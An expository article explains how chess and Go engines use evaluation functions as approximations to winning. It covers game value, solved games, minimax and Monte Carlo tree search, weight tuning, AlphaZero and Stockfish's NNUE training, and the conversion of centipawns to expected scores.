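# Evaluation functions in chess and Go engines as approximations to winning

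## What winning means to an engine, and why it needs a substitute

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move. Stockfish in chess and KataGo in Go, for example, play far better than any human. An engine's evaluation function is a rule or neural network that gives a position a number meant to reflect how good it is for one side. The engine searches some moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best number. Shannon (1950) proposed this division between search and evaluation in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, and engines still follow it, though almost every component has changed since.

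An engine usually cannot compute winning, so it uses the evaluation function's number as a substitute. Winning can mean more than one thing, and some meanings are harder to compute than others.

### Three senses of winning

In the plainest sense, winning is a result of a finished game. In chess, a few lines of code can recognise checkmate or stalemate. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19×19, and capture opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The game ends after two consecutive passes. Under the rules common in computer Go, each side then counts its stones plus the empty regions that only its stones border, and White adds the komi, a fixed compensation for moving second. A program can do this count quickly, but only once the game is over and there are no more moves to choose.

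The game value of an unfinished position is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. Shannon, drawing on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, pointed out that in every chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. He added that this is in practice an existence theorem, since nobody has a workable method for telling which is true of a typical position. He also imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours and look at the board. Before either moves, one resigns or they agree to a draw.

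Because real players make mistakes, the expected score of a position also matters. This is the average result from that position between given players, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Suppose Black can hold a position only by finding six difficult moves in a row. Its game value is a draw, so White's expected score is 0.5 between perfect players, but it might be 0.9 between two club players. Shannon had the same contrast in mind when he remarked that a position may be an easy win with an extra queen and a very difficult one with an extra pawn, although both are equally won between his two perfect players.

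The move with the best game value may not have the best expected score. In a drawn but tricky position, White might exchange pieces into a dead draw, which preserves the game value but gives up most of the practical winning chances. White might instead set a trap that loses if the opponent finds the one correct reply. Against an opponent who rarely finds it, the trap raises the expected score even though it lowers the game value from a draw to a loss.

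### Working backwards, and how far that gets

The definition of game value also gives a way to compute it. The rules fix the value of every position in which the game has ended. The value of a position one ply (one move by one player) earlier depends on the positions its moves lead to. It is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, drawn if no move wins but at least one draws, and lost otherwise. Repeating this step eventually gives the value of the starting position.

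Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed the outcome of every position in Connect Four, the game of dropping discs into a 7×6 frame to get four in a row. The program generated every position that can arise at each of the 42 plies, then worked backwards from the full board to the empty one, marking each position as a win, draw or loss. It ran for 47 hours on a single processor core and produced a table of 89.6 gigabytes. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, though perfect defence delays it until ply 41.

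For chess the recipe fails on size. Shannon took about 30 legal moves as typical, so that a move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives $10^{120}$ lines of play. He put the time for a machine checking a million lines a second at more than $10^{90}$ years. (The division actually comes to about $10^{106}$.)

Many of those lines pass through the same positions, so a table of positions would be far smaller than a list of games, but still far too large to build. Shannon's rough estimate was $10^{43}$ positions. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, gives a better estimate based on sampling. He had a way to number $8.7 \times 10^{45}$ candidate positions, which include every legal one. He drew two million of them at random and, with help from others, determined whether a game could reach each one. About one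 in eighteen was legal, which gives $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ with a margin of error under one per cent. That is some $10^{32}$ times as many as the roughly 4.5 trillion positions in Connect Four. Working backwards does work for chess positions with only a few pieces left, and the resulting databases, called tablebases, provide one of the few exact checks on an engine's evaluations.

Go has even more possible positions than chess. Each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about $1.74 \times 10^{172}$ arrangements, according to MathWorld. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal arrangements, which is about $2.08 \times 10^{170}$, or a little over 1% of the total. The number of possible games exceeds a googolplex, a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*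 (2016). That count includes every legal game, however absurd, so it is not directly comparable with Shannon's $10^{120}$ for chess, which assumes games of ordinary length.

Size alone would not matter if there were a shortcut. Complexity theory partly answers whether one exists by describing how the work grows with the board. Demaine (2001), in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, lists chess, checkers and Go, generalised to boards of any size, as EXPTIME-complete, which means that every possible algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This lower bound is proved, whereas the corresponding claim for Othello depends on an unproved conjecture. The chess result is the subject of *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. For Go, as Tromp and Farnebäck recount, Robson proved it in the 1980s under the basic ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately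 retaking a single stone and so restoring the previous position.

These theorems concern boards of growing size, and they exclude a fast method that works for all sizes. Ordinary chess has one board size and a finite number of positions, and no theorem rules out a compact trick that happens to work at 8×8. For chess and Go as actually played, the practical evidence against such a trick is that nobody has found one.

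### Which games have been solved

*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) sets out the usual definitions. A game is strongly solved when the value of every reachable position is known, and weakly solved when the value of the starting position is known. A weak solution can skip most positions because it only has to cover those that arise when one side follows it.

Böck's Connect Four table is a strong solution. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (Young, 2025) gives another, for a newly released game that lasts at most 14 plies and in which the first player can force a win from 77.7% of the starting deals. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007. The largest familiar board game solved since then is Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play leads to a draw.

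Chess has been solved only on smaller boards. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) shows that a version on a 5×5 board is also a draw, with a proof short enough for a person to check by hand. The work used a modified Stockfish and found positions that Stockfish's evaluation got wrong, with errors of a kind that also occur on the full board. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reports Musk's September 2026 prediction that chess will be entirely solved.

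In the most recent work on Go, *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), Kharma and Schintke solved boards of up to 30 points under the rule that no move may recreate any earlier whole-board position. Black, moving first, captures everything on 5×5 and wins by 25 points, but wins by only 4 on 5×6. The work grew about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. They estimate that 6×6 would take 50 days or more on a machine running 192 threads, and regard it as beyond reach without better methods. If the same growth held up to the full board's 361 points, solving it would take at least $10^{110}$ times the work of 5×6. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but there is no sign that faster hardware will close the gap.

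Earlier researchers had solved Go on the 4×7 board under a simpler repetition rule and found that Black wins all 28 points. Kharma and Schintke found that Black wins by only 12 under a stricter rule. They traced the difference to a late position in which Black must retake a stone to kill a white group. The stricter rule forbids the capture because it would repeat an earlier board, so the group lives. With a komi of 20.5, for example, Black wins with perfect play under the simpler rule, and White wins under the stricter one. A position's game value therefore depends on the exact rules, and sometimes on the moves that came before.

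A proof can occasionally establish a position's value without any calculation. Shannon observed that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw from the start. Either White has a winning first move, or White passes and Black faces the same symmetrical position with no winning move either. Demaine describes a similar argument, due to John Nash, that the first player wins at Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Neither argument shows which moves to play, but an engine has to choose a move in whatever position it is given, so it needs a value it can compute.

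### The evaluation function

Shannon showed that a machine could play perfectly by looking one ply ahead if it could quickly compute an exact evaluation, with +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one. It would evaluate each position it could reach in one move and pick the highest. Looking further would add nothing, since the evaluation already accounts for everything that can follow.

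Such a function does exist for Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap and the player who takes the last match wins. It works by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. The player to move can force a win unless every count is even, in which case the opponent can. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win. Trying each move shows that reducing the 3 to 1 works, because it leaves 001, 100 and 101, with an even count in every column.

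An exact function of this kind would not distinguish mate in one from mate in fifty, so a chess machine using it might play aimlessly for a while in a won position. The fifty-move rule limits how long this can last. Shannon's definition of a position includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and if that number gets too high, the win becomes a draw, so eventually only moves that make progress still score +1. Böck had the same problem in Connect Four, where the table holds only wins, draws and losses, and added a search to find the quickest win.

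Chess and Go have no known function like Nim's. Engines use approximations instead, which a programmer writes by hand or a network learns from games. Shannon thought an approximate evaluation should take a whole range of values, where the exact one takes three, because a fallible player can more easily turn a bigger advantage into a win. An approximate evaluation is a proxy, a quantity that a program optimises in place of the real goal because it cannot compute that goal. It is a graded proxy, both because it scores positions by degrees and because it can match the real goal more or less closely.

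### Minimax search

A crude evaluation adds up the traditional values of White's pieces and subtracts the total for Black's, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. In an example position, material is level and it is White's move. White's queen can take a knight defended by a black pawn, White's rook can take a different black pawn that is attacking a white pawn, or White can make a quiet king move. To keep the tree small, the example gives Black three replies to each move.

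| White's move | Count after one ply | Counts after Black's replies | Lowest of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes knight | +3 | −6, +2, +3 | −6 |
| Rook takes pawn | +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +1 |
| King move | 0 | −1, 0, 0 | −1 |

An engine that looks one ply ahead takes the knight with the queen, because +3 is the highest count. At two plies, the same evaluation scores that capture at −6, because Black will take the queen in reply. The rook's capture is worth +1 whatever Black does, so White should play it.

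This is minimax search. White picks the move with the highest number, on the assumption that Black will pick the reply with the lowest. In symbols, if $f$ is the evaluation, $m$ a move and $r$ a reply, White chooses the $m$ for which

$$\min_{r} f(\text{position after } m \text{ and } r)$$

is greatest. Deeper searches alternate maximum and minimum in the same way, passing the numbers back from the ends of the lines to the present position. As Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, explains, the engine must stop at some depth because it has minutes for a move and cannot reach the end of the game. The method is the backward recipe for game values with approximate numbers at the ends of the lines in place of real results.

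A material count can mislead if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is Black's queen taking White's, the count shows White nine points down, even though White is about to recapture. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress, so engines follow captures beyond the nominal depth. It is harder than it appears to determine whether searching deeper must, in general, improve the choice of move.

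Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as minimax while examining fewer positions. Once the engine has found that the rook's capture guarantees +1, it can reject the queen's capture as soon as it finds the reply worth −6, without examining the other two replies. If every position has 30 moves and the engine examines the best ones first, a four-ply search needs about 1,800 final positions instead of 810,000.

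### Monte Carlo tree search

In Go, minimax never worked well. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates the shift away from it to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) arrived and shocked researchers used to minimax because it deliberately leaves moves unexamined. Unlike minimax, MCTS grows its tree unevenly, towards moves that look promising, and passes values back by averaging.

The search consists of many small steps, called visits or simulations, and their number is the usual measure of how much effort an MCTS engine spends on a move. Each step begins at the current position and selects the move $a$ with the highest value of

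$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average of the evaluations found so far in the search tree below move $a$, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P(a)$ is the probability assigned to the move by the policy network, a neural network trained to suggest moves. $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term, called the exploration term, is large for a move with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits to that move add up. Versions without a policy network use a similar term that depends only on the visit counts.

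Suppose that three moves have had 100 visits between them and that $c$ is 1.

| Move | $P$ | Visits | Average $Q$ | Exploration term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 69 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The search visits move C next, even though C has the worst average, because it has tried C only seven times. The engine then applies the same rule from the opponent's side in the position after C, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. A value network estimates the outcome of the game from that position. Early MCTS programs instead played a quick random game to the end and used the result.

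Suppose the number is 0.16 from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C. The engine includes it in the average of every move on the path, using 0.84 instead for moves the opponent chose. Move C now has eight visits and an average of 0.37. Its sum drops to 0.59, and the next visit goes to B. When the visits run out, the engine usually plays the move with the most visits.

Averaging reacts more slowly than minimax. If the 0.16 came from a reply that refutes move C, minimax would give C that value at once, whereas the average has barely moved. Later visits correct the average, as the selection rule on the opponent's side sends more and more of them to the refutation. If both networks underrate the refutation, the search may not visit it for a long time.

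### Elo ratings

To find out whether one engine wins more than another, developers play them against each other and convert the score into a difference on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human chess players. The scale links rating differences to expected scores. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

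A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. Conversely, an engine that scores 76 out of 100 against an older version has gained about 200 Elo, within the match's margin of error. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and very different matches can produce the same difference. An engine can score 76 points with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

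Elo thus measures expected score against particular opponents, and the highest-rated player may not be the one whose moves best preserve the game value. If chess is a draw, as Shannon supposed on the evidence of master games, a perfect player could draw every game and finish a tournament behind a riskier player who beats the weaker entrants.

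## How evaluation functions are built and tied to results

Programmers can build an evaluation function by choosing its terms and weights by hand, by choosing the terms and fitting the weights to the results of games, or by training a neural network that learns how to combine simple facts about the board. The strongest engines now use networks, but the two older methods make it easier to see what the evaluation measures.

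### Writing the function by hand

Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. In compact notation it is

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each $\Delta$ stands for White's number minus Black's. $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$ is the number of doubled pawns (two on one file), $S$ the number of backward pawns (left behind by their neighbours and unable to advance safely), and $I$ the number of isolated pawns (no friendly pawn on either adjacent file). $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds all the other terms combined, so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

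For example, an evaluation function can score the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.O-O f6, a common line of the Ruy Lopez opening. White has exchanged a bishop for a knight, and Black has two pawns on the c-file, which count here as one doubled pawn.

| Term | White | Black | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material without kings | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Doubled pawns | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |
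| Backward and isolated pawns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal moves | 23 | 33 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

The formula puts Black half a pawn ahead, mainly because Black's bishops and queen have open lines. White's usual next move, 6.d4, frees the other bishop and the queen, which changes the move counts to 31 and 32 and raises the score to +0.4. That one move shifts the evaluation by nearly a pawn, and almost all of the shift comes from the mobility term, whose weight of 0.1 Shannon described as a rough estimate.

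Shannon wanted the evaluation to cover advantages that last longer than the lines the machine calculates, such as passed pawns or a rook on the seventh rank. He left forks and discovered checks to the search. He thought the weights should be set by experiment and suggested a higher-level program that would adjust them based on game results, though he doubted the methods then available were practical.

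A formula of this kind also gives a piece much the same value wherever it stands. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, measured how much accuracy this loses. They took about 12 million pieces from grandmaster games played in 2023, removed each one from its position, and recorded how far Stockfish's evaluation changed. A small network given only the piece's type, colour and square predicted the change with an average error of 78 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). When the group gave the predictor the whole board as well, the error fell to 65. The experiment measures agreement with Stockfish and doesn't test which prediction better forecasts game results. It shows that the value Stockfish gives a piece depends on the pieces around it. Programmers tried to capture this dependence by adding more terms to the formula, each of which needed a weight.

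### Fitting the weights to results

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from 1959, was the first to adjust its own weights. It evaluated a position directly, searched a few moves ahead from the same position, and changed the weights to bring the direct evaluation closer to the value the search returned. The method requires neither expert labels nor game results. Not requiring results is a weakness, because a function that gives every position the same value agrees perfectly with its own search. Samuel kept the weight on piece advantage fixed, which gave the other weights a fixed reference.

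Results of finished games supply a firmer anchor. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, introduced logistic regression to game playing with the Othello program Logistello. If $x_i$ is the list of features of position $i$ and $w$ the list of weights, the predicted chance of winning is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x_i}}$$

This S-shaped function turns any number into a probability. If $R_i$ is the player's score in the game (1, one half or 0), the fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

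$$L(w) = -\sum_i \big[R_i \ln p_i + (1-R_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the player wins and 2.30 if the player loses, so confident errors are expensive.

Buro wanted to estimate the probability that a position is won with optimal play by both sides. He labeled positions from about 60,000 games between early versions of Logistello and another program with the results of those games, which depend on the players' mistakes. He reduced the effect of these mistakes in three ways. Searches found the exact results of positions 20 moves before the end, newer versions of Logistello checked old games for obvious errors, and a minimax calculation over the tree of all the games passed results back from later positions to earlier ones. As a result, a position's label depended more on the best continuations found in any game and less on one player's late blunder.

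However, some mistakes had to stay in the data. Strong players all look after the important features, so those features hardly vary in their games, and a regression would give them little weight. Corners are very valuable in Othello, but the regression could learn this only from games in which a player carelessly lost one. In matches of 200 games, the version with logistic weights scored 61.8% against a version with a quadratic formula, which could account for pairs of features. It scored 55.3% against another linear method, a margin that was not statistically significant in Buro's test.

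Chess programmers adopted a close relative of this method. Österlund (2014), in *Texel's Tuning Method*, tuned about 400 parameters of the chess engine Texel on 8.8 million positions from 64,000 of its own fast games. The loss is the average squared difference between the result and the prediction:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{1+10^{-Kq_i/400}}\right)^2$$

Here $q_i$ is the evaluation in centipawns from White's side, after a short search that plays out captures. The constant $K$ sets the scale. Österlund chose the value that best fitted the existing evaluation, 1.13, and kept it fixed. The fraction is the Elo formula with $Kq_i$ in place of the rating difference, so a one-pawn advantage in Texel's evaluation corresponded to a lead of 113 rating points, or an expected score of 0.66. To improve the weights, a program raises one parameter by one unit and keeps the change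 if $E$ falls. Otherwise, it tries lowering the parameter. It repeats this for all the parameters until no change reduces $E$. The tuning and the changes it prompted gained about 100 Elo in all.

A short calculation shows what this kind of fitting aims at. Take all the positions that look identical to the evaluation function, and let $m$ be the average result of the games they came from. If the function predicts $p$ for all of them, its average squared error is

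$$(m-p)^2 + \text{the variance of the results}$$

Only the first part depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p = m$. The logistic loss is also smallest there. A function that minimizes either loss therefore gives the expected score between the players who supplied the games, averaged over all positions with the same inputs to the function.

Österlund gave an example of how each of these averages can go wrong. The fitted weights included a penalty of 128 centipawns for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. He explained that a queen usually arrives there by taking a "poisoned" pawn, which the opponent is about to win back. The penalty is right on average but badly wrong when the queen has gone to b7 for another reason. The other example is the ending of king, bishop and knight against a lone king, which is nearly always a win but difficult to carry out. An engine that cannot force the win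 will draw all such games, and fitting to those results will make it score the ending as a draw.

Österlund's main worry was that a feature may correlate with winning without helping to cause it. An engine that maximises its evaluation will still choose moves that lead to positions with that feature. The gain in Elo shows that most of the correlations in Texel's data were useful.

Österlund had at first excluded positions in which the short search disagreed strongly with a deeper one, on the theory that they were noise. Putting them back gave the largest single gain, 39 Elo. The engine constantly reaches such positions during a search and needs a reasonable average value for them.

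### Learning the function from self-play

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, replaced the weighted list of features with a neural network and learned from games against itself. Its method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next one. In its simplest form the rule is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]\,\nabla_w V(s_t)$$

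$V(s_t)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that a given player will win from the position at time $t$, $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_w V(s_t)$ gives the direction to change the weights to raise that estimate. If the network rates a position at 0.60 and the next at 0.50, the update lowers the first estimate slightly. After the last move, the actual result replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. The update resembles Samuel's, except that every game ends in a real result. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

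TD-Gammon played at master level. Tesauro suspected that the dice helped, since they force the program into a wide variety of positions. In 1995, Buro noted that the approach had not yet produced a strong program for chess, checkers or Othello, and suggested that in such tactical games a fast, simple evaluation with a deeper search might do as well as a slow one that encodes more knowledge.

Programmers had less to work with in Go, which has nothing like a count of material. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, as Plaat recounts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, simplified the method and applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. It starts from the rules and a network with random weights. For a position $s$ the network returns a value $v$, between −1 for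 a loss and +1 for a win, and a list of move probabilities $p$. A value of 0.2 corresponds to an expected score of 0.6, where a loss scores 0 and a win scores 1.

Training runs in a loop. The current network plays games against itself, with an MCTS search of 800 simulations for each move. For every position in a game, the program stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written $\pi$. When the game ends, it also stores the result $z$ from the point of view of the player to move, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

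$$\ell = (z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

on positions sampled from recent games, and the improved network plays the next games.

The first term is the value loss. Suppose the network gave $v = 0.2$ to a position that the player went on to win. The loss is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and the update raises $v$ for this position and similar ones. By the same argument as for Texel, the average result minimises this term. If positions of some type led to 30 wins, 60 draws and 10 losses in self-play, the best value is 0.2, regardless of each position's game value.

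The second term trains the policy. If a search gave one move 80% of the visits and another 20%, while the network gave each a probability of 50%, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum, 0.50, when the network's probabilities match the visit shares. The network learns to suggest moves immediately that it previously needed a search to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The last term keeps the weights small, to make the network less likely to memorise individual games.

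In this loop, only finished games provide information about winning. The search supplies the policy targets, but it depends on the network's earlier values. If those values are wrong, some games will eventually end differently than predicted, provided one side plays well enough to expose the error. KataGo uses the same loop for Go and also trains its network to predict the final margin and which side will own each point, which gives it more to learn from each game than a single win or loss.

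AlphaZero's values for the chess pieces were close to the traditional ones, even though nobody had given it those values. Researchers at DeepMind calculated them by relating the number of pieces on each side to AlphaZero's predicted results. Tang and colleagues report values of 9.5 for the queen, 5.63 for the rook, 3.33 for the bishop and 3.05 for the knight, compared with Shannon's 9, 5, 3 and 3.

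### NNUE, a network small enough for a fast search

AlphaZero's network is too slow for alpha-beta search. According to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), around 2020 Stockfish examined about 100 million positions a second with its hand-written evaluation, while Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, examined about 40,000. NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a design Yu Nasu invented for shogi, gave Stockfish a learned evaluation. This halved the engine's speed, but Stockfish played considerably better.

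The efficiency comes from the first layer. In the original version for chess, each input is a yes-or-no fact about a king and one other piece, such as "my king is on g1 and my knight is on f3". There are 41,024 inputs from the point of view of each king, and no more than 30 are on at once. Each input has a column of 256 learned weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on. If the knight moves from f3 to e5, one input goes off and another comes on, so the engine subtracts one column and adds another, and does the same for the other king's view. A capture takes one more subtraction, to remove the captured piece. The engine recalculates the whole sum only for a king that has moved.

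The two sums together form a list of 512 numbers. Two layers of 32 units and a single output then turn these into a score for the player to move. The later layers have about 17,500 parameters, compared with 10.5 million in the first, so computing them in full for every position takes little time. The inputs omit some relevant facts, such as whether a king may still castle, but the search handles castling correctly in the lines it examines, which limits the harm.

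Because the inputs link every piece to the position of a king, the network can give a knight near the enemy king a different value from one far away, and later layers can combine these relationships. Developers have since added inputs for which pieces are under threat, in Stockfish 18, and for pairs of pawns, in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026. Shannon's doubled-pawn term also described a relation between two pawns, but in Stockfish training sets the weights.

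### What Stockfish's network is trained to match

The first NNUE networks learned to reproduce the evaluations that Stockfish had produced by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Those searches used a hand-written evaluation that experts had composed and tuned on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays test games between versions of the engine. The networks therefore learned from game results only indirectly, through the tuned evaluation, with the benefit of some lookahead from the search.

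In June 2021 the source of the targets changed when Stockfish adopted a network trained on Leela's data, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). Leela's developers use the same self-play data to train its next networks. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. The training set had grown to over 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations by version 18, and to hundreds of billions for version 19. For version 19, a strong Leela network had rescored every position, replacing the stored evaluation with its own so that all the targets came from the same network.

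The trainer's code, in *lightning module*, shows how a target enters the loss. It first converts a score $x$ into an expected score

$$e(x) = \tfrac12\left[1 + \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-a}{b}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{-x-a}{b}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

The first $\sigma$ is an estimated chance of winning and the second an estimated chance of losing. Half of one plus their difference equals the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. The constant $a$ is the score at which a win becomes as likely as not, and $b$ sets how gradually the chances change around it. The loss for a position is then

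$$\big|\,\lambda\, e(x_{\text{target}}) + (1-\lambda)R - e(x_{\text{net}})\,\big|^{k}$$

where $x_{\text{target}}$ is the stored score, $x_{\text{net}}$ the network's output, $R$ the result of the game the position came from, and $k$ an exponent that makes the loss behave much like a squared error. (The two conversions use separate constants.) With $\lambda = 0$ the network learns from results alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ from scores alone. jdart and Gobbato (2023), in *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation*, discussed the setting on a forum for engine programmers, and jdart understood Stockfish to be using $\lambda = 1$ at the time.

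The choice of $\lambda$ trades noise against bias. A single game's result is a real outcome but a noisy estimate of a position's expected score. If the expected score is 0.75, any one game ends in 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average takes many games to settle. A Leela evaluation is far less noisy because it draws on what Leela learned from millions of games. But if Leela misjudges some type of position, its evaluations are wrong in the same direction every time, and a network trained to copy them will learn the same error however many positions are added.

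Even with $\lambda = 1$, results can influence the training through the choice of positions. *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, from the documentation of Stockfish's trainer, describes an option that randomly skips positions whose evaluation does not fit the game's result. This option helps with some data sets, usually ones that include Leela's data. The trainer also skips positions in which the best move is a capture, for the reason Shannon gave for evaluating only quiet positions. Much of this is trial and error. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes advice on assembling a training set as vague and lacking explanations of why the techniques work.

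Several proxies separate the number that Stockfish maximises from a won game. Stockfish's search returns a value based on NNUE outputs. The NNUE network approximates a much larger Leela network, which it has too few parameters to match exactly. Leela's network was trained on self-play games and, as cp4space describes, on evaluations from searches that used the previous Leela network. The rules of chess score finished games exactly, but these games were between copies of Leela, so Stockfish's number indirectly approximates Leela's expected score against itself.

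According to Stockfish's documentation, its developers also test a proposed network or search change in Fishtest matches, typically over tens of thousands of games, and measure the difference in Elo. A network that matched Leela's evaluations more closely but won fewer games would fail. Game results are therefore used twice, as the original source of the training targets and as the test for adopting a network. However, the test gives only one number for a whole match, so developers can't use it to identify the positions that the network misjudges.

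### From centipawns to expected scores

None of this training keeps a score of +100 equal to the value of a pawn, so one has to work out what +100 means from the results of games played from such positions.

Lichess, a free chess website, converts Stockfish's centipawns into a winning percentage with a curve fitted to games among players rated 2300 on the site:

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{cp}}}$$

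At +100 this gives 59%. The percentage must be an expected score, since it is 50% in a level position, where many games are drawn. For these players, a 100-centipawn lead is worth about as much as a 64-point Elo advantage.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A player loses 25 percentage points by dropping from 0 to −300, but fewer than 5 by dropping from +1000 to +700. For this reason, Lichess uses the percentages to grade players' moves.

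Converting centipawns to expected scores does not change which move a minimax engine chooses, because minimax only compares evaluations and the conversion preserves their order. The scale matters in MCTS because it averages evaluations. Suppose one move leads equally often to +1000 and −100, and another always to +300. Averaging centipawns gives +450 and +300, which favours the first move. Averaging expected scores on the Lichess curve gives 0.69 and 0.75, which favours the second. An engine that averages centipawns would take risks for large advantages it does not need, so MCTS engines average expected scores.

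Stronger players score more from the same advantage. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, jk_182 started with about 4,500 recent tournament games, kept those with a player rated over 2500 and an opponent within 50 points, and fitted the Lichess formula to them. The fitted constant was 0.007545, about twice Lichess's value, which gives an expected score of 68% at +100. From about +300 upwards, grandmasters score less than the fitted curve predicts.

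Stockfish's developers redefined the unit of evaluation in terms of winning chances. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, an evaluation of +1.00, or +100 centipawns, has meant that Stockfish has a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. According to Stockfish's documentation, this applies when Stockfish plays against itself and each side has 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. According to the instructions for fitting the model, in a copy of Stockfish's repository, the reference point for the scale is move 32, but the scripts can instead tie the scale to the amount of material left on the board.

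A 50% chance of winning gives an expected score above 50% if some of the other games are drawn, because a draw counts as half a point. According to the same documentation, nearly all games between equal Stockfishes end in a draw at an evaluation of 0.00. Losses are even rarer at +1.00, so Stockfish draws almost all the games it does not win there, and its expected score is about $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A user in the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation* recalled seeing the same figure in the project's graph, along with an expected score of nearly 100% at +2.00.

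| Evaluation | Lichess players rated 2300 | Grandmasters | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +100 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| +200 | 0.68 | 0.82 | nearly 1 |
| +300 | 0.75 | 0.91 (somewhat too high) | nearly 1 |

The comparison is approximate because different versions of Stockfish give somewhat different numbers for the same position, but this variation is far too small to explain the differences between the columns. A 2300-rated player needs an advantage of about +300 to score as well as Stockfish does from +100.

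The position's game value is the same in every column, but weaker players more often make mistakes that change it. The time available and the stage of the game also matter. When Stockfish's developers first fitted winning chances to their test games in 2020, they found that +1 early in the middlegame was more likely to lead to a win than +1 in a late endgame, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), which reproduces the developers' notes on each change.

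The developers have to refit the model as the engine changes. Stockfish computes scores in internal units and divides them by a constant to convert them to pawns. The developers set this constant to 361 in November 2022, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859* (2022). In January 2026 they raised it from 377 to 385 based on 3.1 million games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). An internal score of 385 would have appeared as +1.07 in November 2022 and as +1.00 after the 2026 change.

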